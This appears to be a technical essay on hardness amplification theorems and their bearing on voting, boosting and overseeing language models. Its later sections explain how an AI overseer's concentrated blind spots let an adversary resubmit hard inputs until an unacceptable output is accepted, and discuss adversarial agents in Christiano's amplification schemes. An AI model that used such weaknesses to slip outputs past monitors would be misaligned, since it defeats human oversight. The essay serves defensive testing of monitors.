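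This restriction leaves a small gap, because the smaller circuit has about γ²s·log(s)/log(γ²s) gates. For γ = 0.01, the extra factor log(s)/log(γ²s) is 3 when s = 10⁶ and 1.5 when s = 10¹². When s is close to 1/γ², only the theorem of Blanc and colleagues gives the full loss.

Whether the loss must depend on δ is also open. The best known lemma loses a factor of log(1/δ)/γ², but only the 1/γ² part is known to be necessary for every proof. The log(1/δ) part is about 14 when δ is one in a million. The lower bound of Lu and colleagues includes it, so any proof that avoids it cannot be strongly black-box. A lemma that loses less than 1/γ² would need an additional assumption about f, because no proof can achieve that for all functions.

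### What counts as a black-box amplification proof

The tightness results for the hard-core lemma do not carry over to the XOR lemma. Blanc and colleagues describe a similar theorem for it as a well-known challenge, and Viola's counterexample to the "dream version" covers only tiny correlations. The general limits on hardness amplification therefore concern proofs. Shaltiel and Viola (2010), in *Hardness Amplification Proofs Require Majority*, define a black-box proof as having two parts:

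- A construction turns any function f into a new function F. In the XOR lemma, F is the parity of f on k instances.
- A collection of circuits, called reductions, can query another function h. For every f and every h that agrees with F on more than a fraction 1/2 + γ of inputs, at least one reduction in the collection computes f with an error below δ.

The choice of reduction may depend on f and h in any way, so picking one out of 2^a reductions amounts to a bits of advice. h can be any function, including one that no reasonable circuit computes. When h has a circuit, each query becomes a copy of that circuit, so a proof that needs q queries loses a factor of q in circuit size, as in the hard-core lemma.

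Shaltiel and Viola proved that a reduction that chooses all its queries in advance must make a number of queries q at least of order log(1/δ)/γ². For δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, this is about 30,000 queries, ignoring constants. Impagliazzo's proof of the XOR lemma, when it uses the hard-core sets of Klivans and Servedio, needs at most a constant factor more queries than this lower bound.

### Telling biased coins from fair ones

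Black-box amplification has limits because a reduction can be used to test whether coins are biased. Let f be a random function, let F be the amplified function built from it, and let h equal F with random errors, so that h is right on each input with probability 1/2 + γ. Some reduction must then recover f with error δ. If each error instead occurs with probability 1/2, h is a random function that carries no information about f, so every reduction is right about half the time.

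For a typical input x, the reduction's answer depends on q values of h, each of which is a value of F that a coin toss may have flipped. We can therefore use any q coin tosses to decide the flips and check whether the reduction outputs f(x). It does so with probability at least about 1 − δ if the coins have a bias of γ towards leaving F unchanged, and about 1/2 if they are fair.

No test can do this with few tosses. It must fail on about half of all sequences of fair tosses, and the biased coins must produce those sequences with probability at most δ. The best test fails whenever fewer than half of the tosses agree with the bias. With γ = 0.1, it needs about 67 tosses to bring the biased coins' probability of failing below 5 per cent, and with γ = 0.01 it needs about 6,800.

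The argument has a gap, because the choice of reduction may depend on the coin tosses. With *a* bits of advice, some reduction works for at least a 2^−*a* fraction of the error patterns, but within this fraction the tosses are no longer independent. For example, the advice could guarantee that a particular toss came up heads. Shaltiel and Viola show that, for a fixed accuracy, we can leave out about *a*·*q* tosses so that any *q* of the rest still look almost like independent coins.

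### Why the reduction must be able to compute majority

Even a black-box proof of the hard-core lemma needs majority, as a short example by Lu and colleagues shows. Let the predictors be the individual input bits, and let f be the majority of 99 of them. On every input, at least 50 of the 99 bits equal f, so there is no hard-core set for advantages below 0.005. A black-box proof must then produce a circuit that approximates f, and therefore majority, from predictors that only return input bits.

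For amplification, the coin test gives the same requirement. Suppose a string of 100 bits has either 50 or 51 ones. A randomly chosen bit is then 1 with probability 50 or 51 per cent, so feeding randomly chosen bits to the coin test for γ = 0.01 tells the two cases apart. Distinguishing such close counts is the hard part of computing a majority. Shaltiel and Viola prove that a constant-depth circuit with access to a reduction's rule for combining its q answers on a few inputs can compute the majority of 1/γ bits.

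This matters most for constant-depth circuits, which have a fixed number of layers but allow each gate any number of inputs. Small circuits of this type cannot compute majority, even with added parity gates. To contradict the assumption that f is hard for a class of circuits, the reduction must belong to that class. So if a class cannot compute majority, black-box proofs cannot amplify hardness against it very far. Polynomial-size constant-depth circuits can serve as reductions only for advantages down to about 1/(log n)^c, for a constant c, whereas the usual generators need 1/n or less.

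Shaltiel and Viola call the result a "lose-lose" situation. For constant-depth circuits with parity gates, we can prove that some explicit functions are mildly hard but cannot amplify this hardness. Once we add majority gates, amplification works, but nobody has proved the lower bounds it requires. A theorem by Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich suggests that current techniques cannot prove them if strong cryptography exists within this class. In *Indistinguishability by adaptive procedures with advice*, Grinberg, Shaltiel and Viola (2018) report that the best known pseudorandom generators against constant-depth circuits with parity gates need a seed nearly as long as their output.

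Adam Klivans observed that a constant-depth reduction with a single majority gate is enough for amplification, so the majority requirement is tight. The difficulty also extends to pseudorandom generators, and *Constant-error pseudorandomness proofs from hardness require majority* concerns those that only have to fool observers up to a constant error.

### When queries depend on earlier answers

Shaltiel and Viola's theorem does not cover adaptive reductions, which choose each query after seeing the previous answers. *Lower bounds on the query complexity of non-uniform and adaptive reductions* gave the first lower bound for adaptive reductions with advice, but that bound is only of order 1/γ queries.

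Grinberg and colleagues give an example that shows why the older argument fails. Suppose one bit of advice guarantees that the first 20 tosses, read as a binary number, give the position of a toss that came up 0. An adaptive reduction can read those 20 tosses and then the toss at that position. It always finds a 0, so 21 queries are enough to distinguish these tosses from random ones. A reduction that chooses its queries in advance would have to read a large share of about a million positions.

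Leaving out a few positions does not help if the reduction can still query them. Grinberg and colleagues instead fix the values of a small set of tosses. In the example, these would be the 20 pointer tosses and the toss they point to. They prove that this can always be done so that no reduction with q queries can distinguish the remaining tosses from independent coins, even if it also queries the fixed ones. Both limits therefore hold for adaptive reductions with advice. Such reductions need on the order of log(1/δ)/γ² queries, and they can be used to compute majority on about 1/γ bits.

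*Query complexity lower bounds for local list-decoding and hard-core predicates* extends the query bound to error-correcting codes with extremely long encodings and very long candidate lists, when messages have k bits and γ is 1/k^c for some constant c > 0. The Goldreich–Levin method matches this bound, so using another code instead would not save queries.

Shimizu and Yasunaga extended the bound to functions whose values are numbers modulo a prime p. A random guess is then correct with probability 1/p, and h is correct with probability (1 + ε)/p. They prove that even adaptive reductions need on the order of p·log(1/δ)/ε² queries. The task is like telling a slightly loaded p-sided die from a fair one. If p = 101 and ε = 0.1, one face of the loaded die comes up 1.09 per cent of the time instead of 0.99, and telling the dice apart takes on the order of 10,000 rolls. A coin with the same relative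 bias takes about 100 tosses. The circuit size in their own XOR lemma shrinks by a factor polynomial in p, and the query bound shows that no black-box proof can make that factor logarithmic in p.

### Proofs that escape the limits on amplification

The majority requirement does not apply to the direct product because its output is not a single bit. A reduction can check the answers on other instances and use the first set that passes, without taking a vote. If h gets all k values right with probability γ, the proof by Goldreich, Nisan and Wigderson works in constant depth with about log(1/δ)/γ queries, or 300 for γ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, instead of 30,000. Grinberg and colleagues prove that this number is the best possible for black-box proofs. They show the same for errorless amplification, where h may decline to answer but is never wrong. The saving disappears when we convert the direct product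 into a single hard bit, because the conversion is subject to the limits for yes/no functions.

The majority theorems also assume that f starts out only mildly hard. They do not cover a proof that starts with an advantage of 1/n and reduces it to 1/n², a case Shaltiel and Viola left open.

A proof can also use specific properties of f, whereas a black-box construction has to work for every function. For example, parity is extremely hard for constant-depth circuits without parity gates, and the proof does not amplify a milder hardness result.

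Finally, a proof could use the fact that h has a small circuit. In the coin argument, h is F with random errors, and no small circuit computes it. The argument therefore does not show that small circuits can predict F. A proof that examined the circuit for h, or used a property that all small circuits share, could in principle need fewer queries or avoid majority.

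## Judging whether repeated AI calls will add up to a strong guarantee

Calling a language model many times and combining its answers is a black-box method because it uses only the answers. The theorems so far are about circuits and functions with fixed right answers, not language models. Applying them to AI calls is therefore an inference, and each application requires an assumption about the model that the theorems cannot prove.

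| What holds for a single call | How to combine calls | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| On every input, it is right with probability at least 1/2 + γ over fresh randomness | Majority vote of n calls on the same input | Error at most exp(−2γ²n) on every input |
| On average over inputs, it is right with probability 1/2 + γ | The same vote | No guarantee, and the error can rise |
| On every dense reweighting of labelled inputs, some available prompt or model has advantage γ | Boosting | Error below δ over all the inputs |
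| Every solver with given resources fails on at least a fraction δ of tasks | Demand right answers on k independent tasks | Somewhat weaker solvers pass with probability at most (1 − δ)^k plus an error term |

### A vote on one input

Fresh randomness means that the model samples a new answer for each call. If the calls share only the model and the prompt, the samples are independent for any fixed input. At temperature zero, a model returns nearly the same answer every time, so a hundred calls are about as useful as one.

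The bound in the first row is Hoeffding's inequality, which *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) applies to votes among unreliable problem-solvers. With γ = 0.1 and a target error of 0.1 per cent, it gives about 345 calls, though adding up the exact probabilities shows that about 235 are enough. Halving γ to 0.05 quadruples the bound to about 1,380 calls. Constant-depth circuits have difficulty computing majority, but here an ordinary program can count the votes.

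When there are several possible answers and the wrong ones scatter, a vote can work even if each call is right less than half the time. McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987), in *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*, studied votes among independently written versions of a program. They showed that with r possible outputs, and wrong outputs all equally likely, choosing the most common output works if each version is right more than 1/r of the time. With three possible answers, if a model is right 40 per cent of the time and gives each wrong answer 30 per cent of the time, the right answer will eventually win the vote as calls are added. By a bound that Aksu gives for this case, reaching 0.1 per cent error takes about 1,500 calls.

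If all the wrong votes go to the same answer, the threshold returns to one half. McAllister and his co-authors warned that this can happen even with many possible outputs, when one fault shows up much more often than the others. They also stressed that versions can agree on a wrong answer. With only two possible outputs, all the wrong versions must agree.

### When accuracy holds only on average

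Suppose a model is wrong 5 per cent of the time on every input. A majority vote of 11 independent calls is wrong only if at least six of them are, which happens about 6 times in a million. Now suppose the model is always right on 90 per cent of inputs and right half the time on the other 10 per cent. Its average error is still 5 per cent, but a majority vote is also wrong 5 per cent of the time on average, whether it uses 11 calls or 11,000.

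Voting can also increase the error. If the model is always right on 90 per cent of inputs but wrong 80 per cent of the time on the rest, its average error is 8 per cent. On the difficult inputs, a vote of 11 is wrong 98.8 per cent of the time, which raises the overall error to 9.9 per cent. Average accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether a vote will remove nearly all the errors or add to them.

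A theorem of Aksu covers all of these cases. The voters share a hidden factor S, and given S, each is right independently with probability p(S). As the number of voters grows, the majority's error tends to the probability that p(S) is below one half, provided that p(S) is never exactly one half. For repeated calls, we can take S to be the input itself. The majority's error then tends to the share of inputs on which a single call is wrong more than half the time, plus half the share on which it is right exactly half the time.

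*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) has models predict how individual people would vote. Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for at least 99.3 per cent of voters, and five runs did no better than one for the worst-served groups. The paper attributes this to errors that are not independent. If each run was sampled afresh, a more exact explanation is that the other half of the assumption fails, because the model is not usually right about every voter.

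The way a scheme counts its votes matters much less than whether the votes fail together. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) compares a majority of nine votes with a majority of three majorities of three. If each vote errs independently 5 per cent of the time, the first method errs about 33 times in a million and the second about 157 times. But if, in 2 per cent of cases, a shared failure makes each vote wrong with probability 0.9, both methods err about 2 per cent of the time.

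Disagreement among the calls can be a useful warning. On an input where the model's answer is a coin toss, 11 calls all agree only about once in a thousand times, so nearly all such inputs produce a split vote and can go to a different judge. Inputs on which the model is consistently wrong produce no such warning.

### Checking an answer several times

Some schemes check a candidate answer instead of voting on it. Aksu measures a checker by Λ, its chance of accepting a right answer divided by its chance of accepting a wrong one. Each independent acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is right by Λ. Suppose a model is right 55 per cent of the time, and the checker accepts 80 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones, so Λ is 4. Five independent acceptances raise the odds from 1.22 to about 1,250, or 99.9 per cent reliability. This takes a few dozen calls, including those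 for rejected candidates, compared with about 1,400 for voting.

The five checks must err independently, given whether the answer is right. Suppose the checker always accepts the same 80 per cent of right answers and the same 20 per cent of wrong ones. The first check still raises reliability from 55 to 83 per cent, but the other four add nothing because they always return the same verdict. Repeating a checker can therefore be useless even if its Λ is good on average.

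### When boosting applies

With language models, a new predictor for the inputs that earlier ones got wrong could come from changing the prompt, switching models or fine-tuning, but not from rerunning the same prompt. The labels must come from another source, because the same model's labels would contain the errors that boosting is supposed to remove.

In the coin-toss example, the difficult tenth of the inputs is a hard-core set of density 2δ for that model and prompt, with δ = 5 per cent. Boosting helps only if some other prompt or model does better than guessing on those inputs. This needn't be known in advance, because a booster that gets stuck produces a useful result, a weighting of the inputs on which everything it tried has failed.

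Boosting takes more calls than a vote with a guarantee on every input, because each new input needs one call to every predictor the booster uses, and there may be about 1,200 of them when δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1. The result also applies only to new inputs that resemble the labelled sample.

### When the solver should fail

The last row of the table covers cases where someone wants an untrusted system to fail, such as a test that only a more capable or better-informed system should pass. The direct product theorem applies here. If the system fails each task 5 per cent of the time, 90 independent tasks are enough to reduce its chance of passing them all to about 1 per cent.

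The theorem assumes that every solver with the given resources fails 5 per cent of the time, but a measured failure rate applies only to the solver tested. Tasks written from one template also may not be independent. If a single trick solves all of them and the system has a 30 per cent chance of having learned it in training, the system has at least a 30 per cent chance of passing them all, however many there are.

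### Reliability and security amplification

In 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, drew a similar distinction between capability amplification and reliability amplification. Capability amplification combines many copies of a weak agent into a slower but more capable system. A simple combination becomes less reliable as it grows. If ten decisions each have an independent 1 per cent chance of going badly and one bad decision spoils the result, the result is bad almost 10 per cent of the time. Christiano called the task of reducing this failure rate reliability amplification.

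His model is a mixture from which a drawn agent is adversarial with probability ε and otherwise aligned, meaning that it tries to do what its users want. He proposed drawing three agents, letting them talk, having each propose an action, and then holding a vote in which each agent may approve several proposals. The system picks at random from the proposals with the most approvals.

With ε = 1 per cent, at least two of the three agents are adversarial about 3 times in 10,000, and Christiano treats those cases as lost. Exactly one is adversarial 2.9 per cent of the time. If the bad proposal wins a third of those votes, as it would if the aligned agents could not tell good proposals from bad, the total failure rate is still about 1 per cent. If it wins a tenth of them, the rate falls to about 0.3 per cent. In the best case it never wins, and the rate is about 0.03 per cent, which is on the order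 of ε².

Christiano listed several obstacles that ordinary redundant computing does not face:

- There may be many good answers. If an agent picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one, and copies with good answers cannot recognise each other's, nothing brings the failure rate below 1 per cent.
- In a sequence of decisions, each agent may have its own plan. Choosing one agent's first action commits the group to a plan that only that agent knows, so the others can't take over if it fails. The agents need a shared plan.
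- The agents must have similar abilities. At least one of the three is adversarial with probability about 3ε, so an adversary clever enough to win most votes makes the group less reliable than a single agent.
- The agents spend part of their time arguing, which leaves less for the decision itself.

All of this assumes that failure depends on which agent is drawn, not on the input. A forum commenter objected that if the agent usually fails on some questions, voting makes failure on those questions more likely. With an 80 per cent failure rate, a majority vote of three fails about 90 per cent of the time. The commenter then recognised this as the problem Christiano called security amplification, and asked why an agent whose failures do not depend on its input should ever fail.

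Christiano describes security as the difficulty of finding an input on which a system behaves badly. Ten copies of an agent that read the same misleading argument may all fall for it, so he looked for a way to keep any one copy from seeing a whole dangerous input. In meta-execution, each copy sees only a small part of the input and answers a small question about it. If a certain phrase makes the agent fail, an attacker can't just send the phrase, but has to create a situation in which the copies put it together themselves. The copies can make this harder by acting partly at random.

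Christiano later measured the complexity of a question by how rarely a random process would produce it. He hoped that complicated questions could always be split into simpler ones until every piece was too simple to contain an attack. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions would contain no attack, but not 10³⁰. Splitting also reduces ability, because a system in which nobody reads a whole sentence translates it worse. In a later note, he wrote that meta-execution clearly cannot work on its own, although he still found the basic approach plausible.

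Neither proposal comes with a theorem like those for circuits, so the comparison is an inference. As with circuits, more draws reduce failures caused by the agent's randomness, but failures caused by the input need a different method.

### Long chains of steps

If each step of a 1,000-step task has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong and any mistake ruins the result, the task succeeds about 4 times in 100,000. This calculation assumes only that each step has a 1 per cent error rate when all the earlier steps were right. It is not an application of the direct product theorem, because each step takes the previous step's output as its input.

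*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) notes that its bound for chains uses only error rates conditional on a correct history, so dependence between steps does not affect the bound. In its experiments, models made an error on 3.1 per cent of steps after a correct step and 8.9 per cent after an error. In longer agent runs on software, computer-use and scientific tasks, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) finds that one wrong step makes the next 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. Counting every wrong step in such runs therefore overestimates how often a step goes wrong after a correct history.

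If the error rate is low on every step, taking a majority vote at each step can make a long chain reliable with a modest increase in calls. If each call is independently wrong 1 per cent of the time, a majority vote of five is wrong about once in 100,000 steps. By the union bound, a chain of 1,000 such steps then succeeds at least 99 per cent of the time, using five times as many calls. But if the 1 per cent is an average over 990 steps that the model always gets right and ten that it always gets wrong, the chain never succeeds, with or without voting.

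### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested this remedy on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Earlier work had found that leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

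Their system, MAKER, used a separate call for each move. The call received the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the resulting position. For each move, the system collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. It discarded answers longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because the researchers had found that such answers were often signs of confused reasoning.

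Suppose each call is right with probability p, all wrong answers are the same, and voting continues until one answer leads by k votes. The right answer then wins with probability p^k/(p^k + (1 − p)^k). With an error rate of 0.1 per cent and k = 3, the vote fails about once in a billion moves, so a solution of about a million moves fails about 0.1 per cent of the time. Without voting, the chance of a perfect solution would be less than one in 10^455.

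The lead needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The researchers estimated the error rate on a sample of moves and set the lead to give a 95 per cent chance of success. By their formula, a lead of three meets that target for error rates up to about 0.36 per cent. The system got every move right using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning. The researchers chose it because it had the lowest projected cost among the proprietary models they compared.

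Giving each call more steps would have raised the total cost steeply, because two votes match only if every step in them matches. With a 1 per cent error rate per step and the same required lead, the paper's formula gives a total cost about 2.7 times as high for calls of 100 steps and about 23,000 times as high for calls of 1,000 steps.

The puzzle suited voting because the strategy was fixed, each position had exactly one right next move, and a short text contained all the information a call needed. Errors were also spread across different moves, with no move going wrong in both of two runs on the same 10,000 sampled moves. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this with a ten-disk version in which one call writes out many moves. Accuracy declines with length in a way that fits an accumulation of small random errors.

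Even so, a few moves were much harder than the rest. Move 10,241 took 18 votes. The vote was close because, in some of the sample answers, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one and chose an illegal move. Two of the wrong answers made the same move but wrote down different positions afterwards, so their votes were counted separately. The right answer won, and its lead kept growing with further samples.

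Discarding long or badly formatted answers also helped. If all moves were equally hard, the first two votes should both be wrong on at most one or two of the million moves. They were both wrong much more often when the system accepted long answers and repaired bad formatting. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a single step with an abnormally high error rate can make a long task fail, and that other tasks may need better ways to make errors independent.

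### Where the same design failed

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried one call per step with the same kind of vote on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. Red and blue pieces start at opposite ends of a row and have to change places, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves for n pieces of each colour. They again put the solution strategy in the prompt. OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded in 76 per cent of attempts with 11 pieces of each colour, 16 per cent with 12 and none with 13, which takes only 195 moves.

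In tests on the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8 per cent on every move. On Checkers Jumping, it was close to zero on most moves but above 50 per cent on a few. A typical mistake was to drop one piece when copying a long row of identical red ones. More votes do not help on a move where the model usually makes the same mistake. If it gives the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time and the right answer otherwise, the right answer wins the vote 23 per cent of the time when the required lead is three, and under 2 per cent of the time when it is ten.

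The paper's own method, LEAD, asks for several independent answers and accepts them if they all agree. Otherwise, it asks the model for the next eight moves, starting from both the current position and the previous one, and takes a vote on the current move among these sequences. The extra context changes the input, so a move that is hard in isolation may become easy. With 15 pieces of each colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right half the time when it started at that move, but always when it started two moves earlier. With 13 pieces of each colour, LEAD raised o4-mini's success rate from zero to 76 per cent, using nearly five times as many tokens as voting.

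LEAD still depends on disagreement between answers to find the hard moves. With 17 pieces of each colour, GPT-5.2 agreed on a wrong answer so often that Pushkin and Abbé had to increase the first round from 17 answers to 70. If the same wrong answer comes up 90 per cent of the time, all 17 answers will agree on it in 17 per cent of cases, and all 70 in 0.06 per cent. If it comes up every time, sampling the same model more won't reveal the problem, but using another model might, because the hard moves were largely different for different models.

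## Testing whether an AI overseer's errors are concentrated

In the puzzle experiments, more votes helped when a model's mistakes were scattered but not when it kept making the same mistake on the same few moves. The distinction also matters for an overseer, an AI system or a person that judges whether another system's outputs are acceptable. An overseer that errs on 5 per cent of outputs may err at random, or it may have a blind spot, a set of inputs on which it errs much more often than on the rest, even when asked repeatedly. Safety arguments already depend on this difference. For example, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes an argument that relies on checking code changes with tools "whose blind spots don't line up".

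No published work appears to apply the hard-core lemma to AI oversight, so applying it here is an inference.

### A blind spot as a hard-core set

Suppose an overseer accepts or rejects each output within a fixed computation budget per verdict. Each prompt that fits the budget gives one predictor, and these predictors form a class. Gopalan and colleagues' version of the lemma applies to any such class.

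For δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, if every vote of about 300 prompts (ignoring constants) errs on more than 5 per cent of inputs, whatever its threshold, then there is a weighting of the inputs with density at least 10 per cent on which no single prompt is right more than 60 per cent of the time. Rewording the prompt may then change which of these inputs the overseer gets wrong, but it will still get at least 40 per cent of them wrong, by weight.

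If an overseer is right half the time on a set, its verdict on each input may be random, with even odds of being right, or it may always be wrong on half of the inputs and always right on the other half. The lemma does not distinguish these cases, but repeated calls on the same input disagree only in the first case.

### What the analogy needs

The class has to stay the same, because adding a model, raising the budget or splitting the task into parts creates a new class, and the old hard set may be easy for it. A blind spot may even be specific to a single prompt. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), models given a narrow medical task left out critical findings that they would otherwise have reported, and a separate checking process recovered most of them with few false alarms.

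The distribution of inputs also has to stay the same. The 5 per cent error rate and the 10 per cent density describe ordinary inputs, but an adversary can choose inputs from the hard set and raise the error rate to between 40 and 50 per cent. If the overseer accepts or rejects those inputs with equal probability, an adversary who can resubmit gets an unacceptable output accepted after two tries on average. The adversary can also use blind spots too small for the lemma to cover, such as a flaw that affects one input in a million and barely changes δ.

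The lemma assumes that every input has a known right answer. The overseer cannot supply these answers itself, and people most want an overseer where answers are hard to get. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves a related limit on self-assessment. If two inputs produce identical percepts in a system, its reports about itself are the same for both, so it cannot discover from those inputs that it is missing a difference. Inputs a and b in the earlier ten-input example are such a pair for any rule that sees only the predictors' answers. A hard-core set is a more general kind of blind spot, because the overseer may be able to tell the set's inputs apart and still have no prompt that judges them well.

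Boosting can find the hard weighting on a labelled sample, but that weighting does not show whether the next unlabelled output belongs to the hard set.

### Programs that failed together

Engineers faced a similar question decades ago about taking votes among separately written versions of a program. Many assumed the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, using 27 versions of a small anti-missile program. Students at two universities wrote the versions from one specification without discussing the work with each other.

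Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million more and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the tests. But two or more versions failed on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the versions failed independently, and eight versions failed on two of those tests.

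Some of these failures came from the same misunderstanding. Three points lie on a line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every test that the second did. Programs that share a mistake do not always have failures that overlap this much. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, and this made their programs fail together on only eight tests.

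Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* why separately developed programs do not fail independently. Let θ(x) be the fraction of all the programs people might write that fail on input x. Two programs drawn at random from this population both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Their joint failure rate over all inputs is therefore the average of θ², which equals the squared mean of θ plus the variance of θ. Failures are independent only if the variance is zero, meaning that every input is equally difficult.

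θ(x) is the probability that an overseer gets x wrong on a randomly chosen call. The table compares four overseers that all err 5 per cent of the time.

| How the errors are spread | Two calls both wrong | Second call wrong when the first is | Two calls disagree | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% on every input | 0.25% | 5% | 9.5% | 0 |
| 25% on a fifth of inputs | 1.25% | 25% | 7.5% | 0.21 |
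| 50% on a tenth of inputs | 2.5% | 50% | 5% | 0.47 |
| Always, on a twentieth of inputs | 5% | 100% | 0% | 1 |

The last overseer never contradicts itself, and neither does one that is always right, so only labels can tell them apart.

Even mild variation in difficulty matters when the target failure rate is very low. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, about 99 per cent of inputs cause no failures in any program, and no input causes more than a tenth of programs to fail. A majority vote then needs 17 programs to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if the programs failed independently.

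Knight and Leveson's counts show a similar pattern. On average, their programs failed on 0.07 per cent of tests. When one failed, a randomly chosen second program failed on the same test about 1.8 per cent of the time. That is some 26 times the average rate, but the second program was still right in more than 98 per cent of these cases. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, read the experiment as evidence that a second version can help considerably on average, but by less than multiplying failure rates suggests.

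The experiment covered one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines. Supporters of multi-version programming criticized it, and Knight and Leveson called some of their statements inaccurate in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The approach has since become cheaper. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people now use language models to generate many versions of a program from one specification.

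### A test procedure

The following procedure combines Eckhardt and Lee's formula with boosting.

1. Collect inputs whose right verdicts come from a source other than the overseer, and set half of them aside.
2. Fix a pool of prompts and a budget per verdict. Ask about each remaining input many times under each of several prompts, with fresh sampling.
3. Estimate each input's error rate and the rate at which two calls are both wrong. Compare the joint rate with the product of the average error rates.
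4. Shift weight towards the inputs that the calls get wrong, using a booster with a cap, and search the pool for a prompt with an advantage on the new weighting.
5. If a prompt has an advantage, add it to the vote and repeat step 4. Check the advantage on inputs from the half set aside.

With 4,000 labelled inputs, 2,000 remain after the split, and running each of five prompts 20 times per input in step 2 takes 200,000 calls. Detecting concentration takes far fewer. If the overseer has a 5 per cent error rate on every input, two calls will both be wrong on about five of the 2,000 inputs. If it instead errs half the time on a tenth of the inputs and never on the rest, both will be wrong on about 50. Repeating the call only on inputs that the first call got wrong reduces the number of calls further.

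The purpose of calling the overseer many times on each input is to identify which inputs are hard. If each call on an input has a 50 per cent chance of error, the probability that at least eight of 20 calls are wrong is 87 per cent. If each call has a 5 per cent chance of error, that probability is about three in a million.

Squaring the estimated error rates would exaggerate the concentration, because sampling noise adds to their variance. With 20 calls per input and a 5 per cent error rate on every input, the squared estimates average 0.49 per cent, while the true squared rate is 0.25 per cent. Counting the pairs of different calls in which both are wrong avoids this. If k of m calls on an input are wrong, the fraction of such pairs is k(k − 1)/(m(m − 1)).

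Comparing prompts shows whether they share a blind spot. Suppose prompts A and B each err half the time on a tenth of the inputs. If they share the same tenth, both err on 2.5 per cent of inputs. If the tenths do not overlap, they never err together, which is a lower rate than independent errors would give. Eckhardt and Lee's formula describes programs or prompts drawn at random, so a deliberately chosen pair can do better than it predicts.

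Twenty calls cannot distinguish an input that the overseer gets right once in a thousand calls from one that it never gets right. The difference matters in a system that tolerates false alarms and blocks an output after a single rejection. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied the same pattern in small language models that attempted 128 mathematics problems repeatedly and needed only one success on each. For each problem, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts. The average of this chance over all the problems fell much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts, because a few problems had tiny success rates.

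Suppose the chance that one overseer call catches a bad output is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across bad outputs. The average chance that k calls all miss is then 1/(k + 1), or about 9 per cent for ten calls. If each call instead had a 50 per cent chance of catching any given bad output, ten calls would all miss only about 0.1 per cent of them.

Schaeffer and colleagues estimate success rates too small to observe by fitting a distribution to the success counts, including the number of problems with no success. On synthetic data, this predicted the power-law exponent with about a tenth of the error of fitting a curve to the averages. The method depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, so it cannot show whether some inputs have a success rate of exactly zero.

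### What a failed search shows

The weighting in step 4 must include inputs that the overseer gets right. If all its errors were bad outputs that it accepts, and the weighting contained only these, a prompt that rejects everything would always be right but useless as an overseer. A booster avoids this by keeping some weight on easy inputs until the current prompts have little advantage left.

Luck is another problem when the pool is large. If the weighting covers 200 inputs and someone tries 1,000 prompts that are no better than guessing on them, the best prompt will still be right on about 61 per cent of those inputs, but on only about 50 per cent of fresh ones. This is why step 5 uses the other half of the labelled data.

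If the search covers every prompt in a finite pool and none has an advantage, the weighting is hard for that pool on that sample. Generalizing to new inputs takes a sample large enough for the size of the pool. The failed search is only evidence that the weighting is hard for all the prompts someone might write, and the strength of that evidence depends on how varied the pool was. In the Checkers Jumping experiments, adding context helped where further votes had not, so a pool of reworded instructions would have missed the best improvement. A failed search also doesn't show that the weighting is hard for other models. If every prompt contradicts the label on an input, someone should check whether the label is wrong.

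Even when the search succeeds, this kind of testing can't in practice confirm very low error rates. Two overseers that each miss one bad output in 10,000 would both miss one in 100 million if they erred independently. Confirming this would take about 300 million labelled cases without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes for this reason that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption for software that must almost never fail.

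### Measurements on language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different language models make the same mistakes, using 71 models on one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another set of 12,032. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average on the first set and 42 per cent on the second. Random choices would have matched one third of the time on the first set and 13 per cent on the second. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

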